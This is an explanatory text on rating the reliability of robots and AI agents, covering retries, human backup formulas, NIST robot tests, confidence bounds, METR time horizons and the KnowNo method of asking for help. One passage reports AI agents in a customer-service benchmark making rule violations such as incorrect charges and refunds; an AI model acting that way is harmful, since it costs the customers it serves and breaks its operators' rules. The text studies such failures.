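A designer can distinguish random failures from hard limits by testing a robot repeatedly under each condition and recording the results for each condition separately. A robot that fails at random will sometimes succeed and sometimes fail under nearly every condition, while a robot with a hard limit will fail every time under the conditions where that limit applies.

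Wan and colleagues ran every task five times with each model. For the leading models, the share of tasks completed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average success rate. An agent that succeeded 88 percent of the time and failed at random would complete all five runs on only 53 percent of tasks. The leading models therefore mostly failed the same tasks each time, and retries would have helped them little. For GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, the gap was 26.3 points, so many of its failures were intermittent. Wan and colleagues add that an agent acting on live systems cannot always retry without consequences, since an earlier attempt may already have changed something.

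Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes a related argument about data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might face a constant risk of failure per minute of task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent that completed 70 percent of one-hour tasks would complete 49 percent of two-hour tasks. Later analysts, including Ord, found that success fell more slowly than this and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on.

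Zhao shows that this conclusion does not follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance for a hard one. It will complete 70 percent of one-hour tasks and 53 percent of two-hour tasks. That is a slower decline than Ord's rule predicts, although the risk of failure stays constant within each task.

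Repeated runs of the same tasks can separate the two explanations, but only under further assumptions, including that runs of a given task are independent. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, we would expect about 60 percent. Agents running in the same batch may also share a technical fault, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task.

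### When human backup helps

A person who watches a machine can repair some of its failures, but she can also interfere when it is doing well. Let *q* be the machine's failure rate, *c* the share of its failures that she catches and repairs, and *s* the share of its good runs that she spoils. Then

team failure rate = *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*s*.

Suppose a machine fails in 10 percent of runs, or 100 times in 1,000. A person who catches 80 percent of those failures leaves 20. If she also spoils 1 percent of the 900 good runs, she adds 9, so the team fails 29 times, compared with 100 for the machine alone. If she struggles with the same cases as the machine and catches only 30 percent of its failures, the total rises to 79.

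| Machine alone, *q* | Caught, *c* | Spoiled, *s* | Machine and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.9% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1% | 1.1% |

The same person makes a very reliable machine's results worse. The machine in the last row fails once in 1,000 runs, so she has almost no failures to repair and 999 good runs she might spoil. The team fails about eleven times as often as the machine alone.

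Backup reduces the number of failures only if the person repairs more runs than she spoils:

*qc* > (1 − *q*)*s*, or equivalently *q* > *s*/(*c* + *s*).

A person who catches 30 percent of failures and spoils 1 percent of good runs is useful only if the machine fails more than about 3.2 percent of the time. If the person catches 80 percent of failures, the break-even point falls to about 1.2 percent. If the machine fails once in 1,000 runs, even a person who catches every failure must spoil fewer than about one good run in 1,000 to be useful.

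Human backup can also make a long task more likely to succeed. In the ten-step delivery, a person who catches 80 percent of failures and spoils 1 percent of good steps reduces the failure rate per step from 5 percent to 1.95 percent. This raises the chance of completing all ten steps from 60 to about 82 percent. If she never spoiled a step, the chance would be about 90 percent, so the steps she spoils lower it by about 8 percentage points.

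The break-even condition gives every failure equal weight, which is often wrong. Suppose a missed failure wrecks a robot, while an unnecessary intervention only makes it repeat a delivery, and the designer considers the wreck 100 times as bad. In the last row of the table, the person prevents 0.3 wrecks per 1,000 runs, equivalent to 30 repeated deliveries, and causes about 10. She is therefore worth including, although the team fails more often with her. In general, the designer multiplies each side of the condition by the severity of the failures on that side.

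Engineers who design automatic monitors face the same choice. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes scoring a monitor from −1 to 1 by comparing the system's safety with and without it. A negative score means the monitor made the system less safe. Losses from unnecessary interruptions are measured separately. In tests of cameras that guide landing aircraft, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that false alarms often offset large gains in safety. One monitor rejected foggy images effectively but also rejected some that the landing software could have used.

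### People and machines that fail on the same cases

The share of failures that a person catches, *c*, depends on which cases the machine fails on. If those are also the cases she finds hard, she will catch fewer than her general ability suggests. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models this problem for breast cancer screening. In the system it studies, software marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a specialist called a reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

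Their first model treated the software and the reader as two chances to notice a tumour. If each misses 10 percent independently, both miss only 1 percent. But a faint tumour can be hard for both, even when neither influences the other. The chance that both miss is then

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the software and the reader tend to do worse on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do better where the other does worse. The formula for retrying has a variance in place of the covariance, because a retry is exactly as likely to fail on any given case as the original attempt.

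Strigini and colleagues found this model too restrictive, since the software's marks may change how a reader looks at the rest of the image. They replaced it with one based on conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | software misses) × P(software misses) + P(reader misses | software succeeds) × P(software succeeds).

This equation has the same form as the team failure formula. The first conditional probability is 1 − *c*, and the second is *s*, the share of correctly marked cancers that the reader still fails to recall, whether or not she would have recalled them without the software. The equation covers only patients who have cancer, so unnecessary recalls need a separate equation.

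Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures for easy and difficult cases:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in ordinary use | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, if software misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, if software succeeds | 14% | 40% |

The reader catches about 54 percent of the software's misses, although her average over all cases would suggest about 75 percent. The figure is lower because difficult cases make up a tenth of all cases but about two-fifths of the software's misses, and she catches only 10 percent of the difficult ones. A designer who measured her catch rate on a typical mix of cases and used it in the team formula would overestimate her value as a backup.

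A designer can also use the example to decide what to improve. With these figures, the reader misses 18.9 percent of cancers overall. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers that rate only to 18.7 percent, because the reader does almost as well on those cases without correct marks. The same cut on the much rarer difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 percent. With perfect software, the reader would still miss 16.6 percent, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the software has marked. To get below that, the hospital would have to change how the readers work or train them better.

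Estimates of how much the marks help can be misleading. In the difficult group, the reader misses far more often when the software also misses. The marks may explain this difference, or the group may include some cases that are very hard for both the reader and the software. Strigini and colleagues warn that only more detailed data, which may be impossible to collect, could distinguish between these explanations.

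### When the machine, the conditions or the person's workload changes

Improving a machine can reduce the share of its failures that a backup catches. Suppose a driving system makes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000 trips, and its monitor catches the 80 obvious ones but misses the 20 subtle ones, which cause accidents. If engineers then eliminate all the obvious errors, the system makes one-fifth as many errors, but the monitor's catch rate falls from 80 percent to zero and the number of accidents stays at 20. If the new version also makes five more subtle errors, accidents rise to 25.

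Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in simulated driving in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They recorded trips driven by a neural network at several stages of its training, then replayed them with an automatic monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective. The network could even become safer on its own while the car and monitor together became less safe. They present this as proof that the effect can occur in a simple simulation, which does not establish how common it is on real roads. The monitor was software, but the reasoning also applies to a human supervisor who is left with only the subtle errors.

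Conditions can also differ between a trial and ordinary use. Strigini and colleagues imagine a trial in which 20 percent of cases are difficult, twice the usual share. The same readers and software would miss 23.5 percent of cancers in the trial and 18.9 percent in ordinary use. A designer can correct for this if she knows the share of difficult cases in each setting and the failure rates for difficult and easy cases. Changes in the readers are harder to correct for. Readers may become complacent about the software or learn to spot its mistakes, and may look at images differently in a trial with many cancers than in screening, where fewer than 1 percent of patients have cancer.

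A person's response also depends on what the machine tells her. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, note that an operator may fail to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm. If the computer helps with some decisions and harms others, an average can hide these effects. Povyakalo, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, developed a method for estimating them and applied it to data from 50 readers who examined 180 mammograms with and without computer support.

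The team formula also assumes that the person is free whenever the machine fails. Suppose she supervises five robots, and each independently needs her attention 10 percent of the time. When one fails, the chance that none of the other four needs her is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If failures cannot wait and she would catch 80 percent of them when supervising one robot, she will catch only about 52 percent when supervising five. With a 10 percent machine failure rate and 1 percent of good runs spoiled, the team failure rate rises from 2.9 to about 5.7 percent.

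Even that is optimistic if the robots work in the same place. When dusk falls, all five may need her at once, and she can help only one at a time.

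## Rating capability by judgement and by repeated trials

The calculations for retries and human backup require a failure rate. A designer can ask people who know the machine for their judgement, or run it many times and count the failures. People can give a judgement quickly, even before the machine exists, but they seldom include a rate. Trials produce a rate, though it is often rough and applies only to the conditions tested.

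### Readiness levels, driving levels and colours

NASA developed *technology readiness levels* to judge whether a new technology was mature enough for a space mission, and many other organisations now use them. The scale runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have reported only the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in an environment similar to the one it is meant for, and at level 7 it has worked in that environment itself. At level 9, the finished system has worked in actual missions.

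An assessor looks for a successful demonstration, and the scale doesn't record the number of failures. A robot that has fetched a mug in a real kitchen could reach level 7 whether it finds half of all mugs or nearly all of them. The scale deals better with hard limits, because a robot that cannot open doors will fail any demonstration that requires it to open one. Level 9 implies some reliability, since few people would call a system proven if it kept failing, but the scale doesn't specify how reliable the system must be.

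SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4, the car must reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without anyone's help. Levels 3 and 4 apply only within an *operational design domain*, SAE's term for the conditions the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as dry motorways in daylight. Level 5 has no such restriction.

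The driving levels therefore include the operating conditions, which readiness levels often leave vague, but they classify how the car and the driver are meant to divide the work and don't measure how often the car fails. One level 4 taxi could crash ten times as often as another on the same streets and keep its level. A higher level doesn't guarantee a safer car either, since an attentive driver in a level 2 car may well have fewer crashes than a poor level 4 system. The colours in an interdependence analysis table do separate partial reliability from hard limits, but they don't give a failure rate either.

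People who cannot examine a machine often have to judge it from videos. In The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026), Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International complains that the industry has no agreed way to measure what humanoid robots can do and that "marketing videos have filled the gap." A video of one success is weak evidence because the viewer doesn't know how many takes the company discarded. A robot that succeeds half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

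The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed testing humanoid robots on a set of basic walking and handling tasks. Manufacturers could run the tests themselves or bring their robots to a test facility. According to The Robot Report, NIST plans to publish combined results to show the state of the art, under agreements that can keep manufacturers anonymous. Buyers might then learn what the leading robots can do, but not how often a particular robot fails.

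### Deciding whether a run succeeded

Repeated trials still involve human judgement, because someone usually has to decide whether each run succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, then hesitated and tipped the cup over as it put it down. Of three of the researchers who watched, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

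They recommend writing the criterion in advance and in detail. In this case it would require the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back on the table upright. The behaviour's designer should write the criterion and someone else apply it, because a second reader is more likely to notice what it leaves out.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, measured how often people disagree when judging a robot's performance. People watched robots do kitchen and workshop tasks and answered yes-or-no questions about each run. Other people then checked about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with 2.31 percent of the success labels and 6.25 percent of the answers about individual steps.

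This is good agreement if the robot succeeds about half the time. But if it fails once in 100 runs, disagreements at the same rate would outnumber the failures, and nobody could tell from the labels alone whether its success rate was really 99 percent. The figures also describe agreement about runs that people had watched or reviewed against written questions. Two designers who rate a planned robot from its specification have much less information, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how well they would agree.

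Recording each step separately helps show where a system fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three versions of the control software for a two-armed robot that had to flip a pancake and serve it. One version completed only 4 of 23 runs. It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but lifted the pancake afterwards in only 5. A designer who saw these step results might keep this version and ask a person to serve, rather than abandon it for its 17 percent success rate.

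### Standard tests for response robots

Emergency services use response robots to inspect suspected bombs, search collapsed buildings and do other dangerous work. NIST and ASTM International have developed standard tests for these robots. Each test has a written procedure, a way to measure the result and a physical apparatus such as a staircase. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* adds a fault condition, a failure that prevents the robot from completing ten or more repetitions in a row.

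The robot's developer chooses an expert operator, so the result measures the best performance that the robot and an operator can achieve together. The expert controls the robot from a place where she can't see or hear it. NIST scores other operators as a percentage of the expert's performance. If the robot does some of the work autonomously, the tester also records how much of the time the operator has to interact with it.

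NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* sets a usual target of 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. A robot can pass with no failures in 10 repetitions, at most 1 in 20, or at most 3 in 30. It continues to the next ten repetitions only if it has not yet passed. A sponsor who needs a more reliable robot can set stricter thresholds.

The confidence is no higher because a robot has three chances to pass. A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets through the first ten repetitions without a failure about 11 percent of the time. Letting it continue to 20 and then 30 repetitions raises its chance of passing to about 19.5 percent, just under the 20 percent that the target allows. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time passes about 70 percent of trials, so even a robot this good fails about 30 percent of them.

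The tests can also find hard limits. When a robot has mastered one setting, the tester makes the apparatus harder, for example by steepening a ramp, until the robot can no longer pass. NIST repeats tests in the dark and builds apparatus with side clearances of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.4 metres to represent places from aircraft aisles to car parks. A buyer can see the hardest setting a robot managed and its record there.

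Some of the rules favour the developer, who may have a robot attempt a test any number of times and withhold unsuccessful results. A robot that succeeds in 80 percent of repetitions has about a 52 percent chance of passing at least once if it gets one trial under the three-stage rule and, should it fail, up to four more trials of 30 repetitions each. NIST limits the harm by marking a withheld test "abstained" and advising buyers to treat that test as failed if their work depends on it.

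The pass rule also gives every failure the same weight. NIST's guide includes a fictional test form for a robot climbing stairs. The robot loses a track, flips over and drops its camera during 30 repetitions, but it still passes because it failed only three times. During a test, the operator may walk over and spend up to ten minutes repairing the robot, but if it flipped over inside a building with a bomb, the operator might have to abandon it. The form records each fault and when it occurred, so a careful buyer can see what went wrong as well as whether the robot passed.

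### What a run of successes supports

A tester can calculate the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with an unbroken run of successes. The 95 percent lower bound is the success rate *p* at which the chance of *n* successes in a row, *p*ⁿ, is 5 percent:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 successes in 30 trials this gives 0.905, so the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is above about 90 percent. This is a one-sided bound, which guards only against overestimating the robot's success rate. The 83.2 percent quoted earlier for 20 successes is the lower limit of a two-sided interval, and the equivalent limit for 30 successes is 88.4 percent.

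| Success rate to be shown | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials to show. At five minutes a trial, a team could show 90 percent reliability in an afternoon, 99 percent in about 25 hours, and 99.9 percent in about 250 hours. As with a short demonstration, the reliability shown applies only to the conditions tested.

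### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Even a 99.9 percent success rate is far too low for some systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the US Federal Aviation Administration's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that a system meets this target, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take roughly 340 years to log those hours.

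Littlewood and Strigini made a more general version of this argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and an observer begins with no reason to favour one rate over another. After watching it run for *t* hours without a failure, she should put the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without one at

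*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand without one is one half. Being 99 percent sure of the next ten hours requires a record of 990 hours without a failure. A clean record supports confidence only about a period much shorter than the record, and the period that matters for a fleet of aircraft is very long.

An engineer may have reasons to expect a low failure rate before testing, because she knows how the system works, has used similar components and may have proved parts of the software correct. Littlewood and Strigini judged that such evidence could not fill a gap of several orders of magnitude. It can add to the confidence that testing provides, but someone who relies on it to get from thousands of hours to billions has mostly assumed the answer before testing, and needs grounds for that assumption.

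The argument applies to very low failure rates, and it gives no reason to doubt that testing can show 90 or 99 percent reliability. It is stronger for machines whose software changes often, because a new version may fail in new ways. A developer who updates a robot every month can count earlier trials only to the extent that she can show the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

### Failures in the field

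Records of ordinary use can cover more hours than laboratory tests, in more realistic conditions. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) brought together failure records of remotely controlled ground robots used in search and rescue and by the military. It sorted failures by whether the cause was physical or human, what effect each had on the mission and whether people could repair the robot on the spot. These robots belong to an earlier generation, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current machines, but the categories separate failures by severity, which a pass mark cannot do.

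Field engineers often express reliability as the *mean time between failures*. If failures come at a constant rate, a robot with a mean of *M* hours has probability e^(−*t*/*M*) of completing a *t*-hour mission without a failure. A robot that averages ten hours between failures has about an 82 percent chance of getting through a two-hour search, and about a 45 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour shift. Even for the two-hour search, someone has to decide what happens in the 18 percent of cases where the robot fails.

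A low failure count in field records may reflect cautious operators, because people tend to send robots where they expect them to work and to step in when they don't. Conditions also change between missions, so two robots may have different records simply because they did different work.

### Trials of learned robot policies

Many recent robots use a *policy*, software trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and other sensor data into movements. Researchers usually report how often a policy completes a task, but often from very few trials. *PhAIL* (2026) reviews 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 and finds that 10 to 20 trials per condition were typical. None of the 13 included confidence intervals.

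*RoboLab* (2026) reports that with 10 trials and a success rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent interval extends about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. *Physical AI* calculates that a team needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent.

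Starting conditions can affect a robot's success rate more than the policy does. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies for folding a shirt, running each policy five times from each of five starting positions. The overall success rates were 72 and 80 percent. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. If the team had tested one policy mainly from easy positions and the other mainly from hard ones, it would have found a large difference caused by the starting positions rather than the policies.

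The fixed starting positions also helped the team detect a change in the laboratory. One policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four of these positions, but after the team reorganised the room, it succeeded in none of 8. A policy with a true success rate of 65 percent would fail every run in only about one in 4,400 sets of 8 runs. This policy had never failed before from two of the four positions. The team suspected that something in the surroundings had changed. Without a record of the starting positions, the team might have blamed bad luck or the choice of position.

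Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend alternating the policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) accepts this advice but objects that it sets no minimum number of trials. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' worked example, with 20 runs of each policy and a difference of 18 points, the apparently worse policy still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

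The Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 real trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, about 1,800 in all, and 200 per combination in simulation. Before every real trial, the evaluator lined up the objects with a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image. The evaluator then ran all the policies from that scene in random order, without knowing which was which. The team concluded that many of the effects it saw would not have shown up in samples of the usual size, and warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

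Even 50 trials leave a wide interval, about 14 points either way at a success rate of 50 percent, and 50 successes out of 50 would support only a claim that the true rate is at least 94 percent. The team tested only one trained copy of each policy, although training the same policy again can produce a better or worse one. It also made the tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success rates around 50 percent, where differences between policies show best. Its figures are therefore suitable for comparing policies, but not for predicting the success rate on a particular factory line.

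In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, a policy succeeded in only 33.5 percent of runs, largely because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of the 200 runs. When the team altered the lighting, colours and camera positions, the robot no longer froze. The problem appeared under ordinary conditions, although designers tend to look for brittleness in unusual ones. In another task, the real robot did better than the simulated one, apparently because the simulation stopped slow runs that would have succeeded. When the team applied the same time limit to the real runs, their success rate fell to a similar level.

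Most trials also begin from a tidy starting position, which a robot in use may soon leave. *RoboRecover* (2026) started policies partway through a task, after the robot or an object had ended up somewhere unplanned. Every policy did worse, and one policy's success rate fell from 96.83 to 54 percent, even though the task and the criterion for success were the same. A designer who plans to let a robot retry after a mistake needs the second figure, because a retry starts with the robot and objects wherever the first attempt left them.

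Larger samples are becoming more common in 2026. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 120 trials per policy and task, with confidence intervals, on two robots that supplied none of the training data. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) used a group of inexpensive robot arms to run 2,518 trials of 7 policies on 12 tasks, or about 30 for each combination. People labelled each run successful, suboptimal or failed, which separated clumsy successes from clean ones.

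Finer scoring can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a method that scores how far the robot got and stops testing when the result is clear. Establishing a difference between two policies took 18 trials with these scores, compared with 80 when each trial was recorded only as a success or failure. This reduction applies to deciding which policy is better. A user who cares only whether the job gets finished still needs the rate of complete successes.

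### Comparing robots in many places

A single laboratory covers only a narrow range of conditions. *RoboArena* (2025) lets evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, as long as they test two policies in succession without knowing which is which. They record which did better, and the organisers combine the results into a ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that seven academic institutions made 612 such comparisons, and that the ranking matched an exhaustive one more closely than conventional tests at a single site did. RoboColosseum uses the same idea and can direct new trials towards pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain.

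This approach gives up some control over test conditions in exchange for variety. Testing policies in pairs makes up for much of that loss, since both policies face the same kitchen in the same light. But a ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, so the best of seven policies might still fail half the time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* also criticises RoboArena for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the ranking is.

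*RoboDojo* (2026) tests ten policies on 18 real tasks, with ten trials per task. As an absolute reference, it also has expert operators drive the same robots through the same tasks by remote control. If the experts also fail a task, the robot's arms, hands or cameras may be unsuited to it, and better software alone is unlikely to help. If the experts succeed where a policy fails, the hardware can do the task and the policy is the limitation. Ten trials per task are enough to notice that a policy never succeeds, but too few to distinguish an 80 percent success rate from a 95 percent one.

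### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent success

A rating can change greatly with the success rate the rater requires. METR rates each AI agent it tests by its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the agent will complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50 and 80 percent success, based on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

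METR fits a curve on which success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

The horizon at any other success rate *r* is then *h* × ((1 − *r*)/*r*)^(1/*b*). The table applies this formula to two imaginary agents, both with a 50 percent horizon of two hours. Each time task length doubles, the first agent's odds of success halve, while the second's fall by a third.

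| Success demanded | Odds halve | Odds fall by a third |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 1 minute | 3 seconds |

People who quote only the 50 percent figure would rate the agents equally. But someone who needed an agent to complete 20-minute tasks unsupervised four times in five could use the first agent but not the second. The 99 percent figures depend so heavily on the shape of the curve that they are close to guesses. METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not publishing a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would also require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to get reliable human times.

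METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend to the 50 and 80 percent horizons it publishes. Even if that is right, the proportional gap between them will remain. If an agent's 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon today, and both double at the same pace, the ratio will be the same next year, though both horizons will be longer.

The prediction is also an average over tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, gave mixed results on only about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on another third and failed every time on the rest. For a user with one particular task, "50 percent" may mean that the agent will always do it or never will. A few repeated runs of that task would be more informative than the horizon.

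METR's measurements are now reaching the limits of its tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set. Several later models had no published horizon at that point. The estimates also change as METR improves its method. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using a new, larger set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In March, it corrected a mistake in its calculations.

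METR warns that a horizon does not measure how much ordinary work an agent can take over. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it well would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. A horizon therefore describes performance under particular operating conditions, much as a robot might be rated for daylight and dry ground.

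### Whether an AI agent gives the same result twice

Researchers have begun to measure consistency separately from average success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent, built on GPT-5, that operates ordinary computer programs. In ten runs of each task, it succeeded at least once on about 78 percent of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36 percent. It was partially reliable on the roughly 42 percent where it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. It failed every run on the remaining 22 percent, which may be hard limits, though an agent that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts would also usually fail ten times in a row.

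Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its *outcome consistency* is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and they averaged this over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. It is 0.36 if the agent succeeds four times in five, and falls to 0 at one half. With only five runs the scores are somewhat too high. A task on which the agent's chance is exactly one half would average 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly.

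Consistency was low in every model. Over the two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose a good deal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to attempt a task. A weak model can also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time, so a buyer has to consider consistency together with the success rate.

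Wan and colleagues used different tasks and found that leading models mostly failed the same ones each time, so their finding need not contradict that of Rabanser and colleagues. Neither result holds for agents in general. Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools. An agent can be steady on one kind of work and erratic on another, so a user would do best to test it repeatedly on the tasks she intends to give it.

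They also tested the models under slightly different conditions. Most coped well with faults such as a tool that didn't respond, but many did worse when given the same instruction in different words. A customer who asks to "end my plan" may get a different result from one who asks to cancel a subscription. Repeated runs with identical wording would miss this kind of brittleness.

The tests themselves can contain errors. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 original airline customer-service tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models scored markedly better on those, so some of their apparent failures had been caused by errors in the test.

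Rabanser and colleagues kept the severity of errors out of their overall reliability score, because averaging it in would have hidden an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does serious harm in the remaining 1 percent. They separately reported how often agents violated rules and how severe the violations were. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. Another AI model rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity, and it can make mistakes.

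### What a sound rating states

A rating that others can use needs five things: the task with its criterion for success, the conditions, the number of trials, an interval around the success rate, and the severity of the failures. For an imaginary mug-fetching robot it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Put a ceramic mug from a kitchen table upright on a tray within one minute |
| Conditions | Five kitchens, ceiling lights on, robot starts at the table, software version 3 |
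| Trials | 120, of which 108 succeeded |
| Interval | 83 to 94 percent, at 95 percent confidence |
| Severity | 11 failures left the mug unharmed; 1 broke it |

The interval treats the 120 trials as independent. If ten of the twelve failures happened in the same kitchen, the designer should report each kitchen's results separately, because the robot may have a hard limit there. Testing in more kitchens would then be more useful than running more trials in the same five.

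The breakage rate should have its own confidence interval. With one breakage in 120 trials, the true rate could be as high as nearly 4 percent, or about one mug in 26, at 95 percent confidence. If breakages matter much more than missed mugs, this upper limit should determine whether a person has to watch the robot.

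## Robots that estimate their own reliability and ask for help

A robot that succeeded in 108 of 120 trials will probably fail about one run in ten, but this rate doesn't show which runs will fail. If the robot could estimate its chance of success each time, it could act alone when the chance was high and ask for help when it was low. Fong's robot did this with its questions about obstacles, and some robotaxis send similar requests to remote staff. A person then doesn't have to watch every run, but she depends on the robot's estimates, because a robot that asks too often wastes her time and one that asks too seldom doesn't alert her to failures she could have prevented.

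### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A large language model, an AI system trained to predict text, plans the robot's actions. Such models can be very confident in wrong answers. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the model may pick the metal one and start a fire.

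KnowNo has four steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
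4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and she stops the robot if the right action is not among the remaining options.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collect *N* calibration cases and mark the correct action in each. They then give each case a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. If ε is the failure rate they will accept, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

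⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the threshold is 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are nine calibration cases and the acceptable failure rate is 20 percent. The model's confidence in the correct action was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each case's score is one minus that confidence. The cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps any option with a confidence of at least 0.30. If a person asks for "my mug" and the model gives 0.48 to the blue mug and 0.41 to the white one, both remain and the robot asks which one to fetch. If the person asks for "the blue mug" and the model gives it 0.88, only that option remains and the robot fetches it.

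The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine old ones. Its score therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the correct action reaches the threshold. This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable. A worse model leads to a lower threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often.

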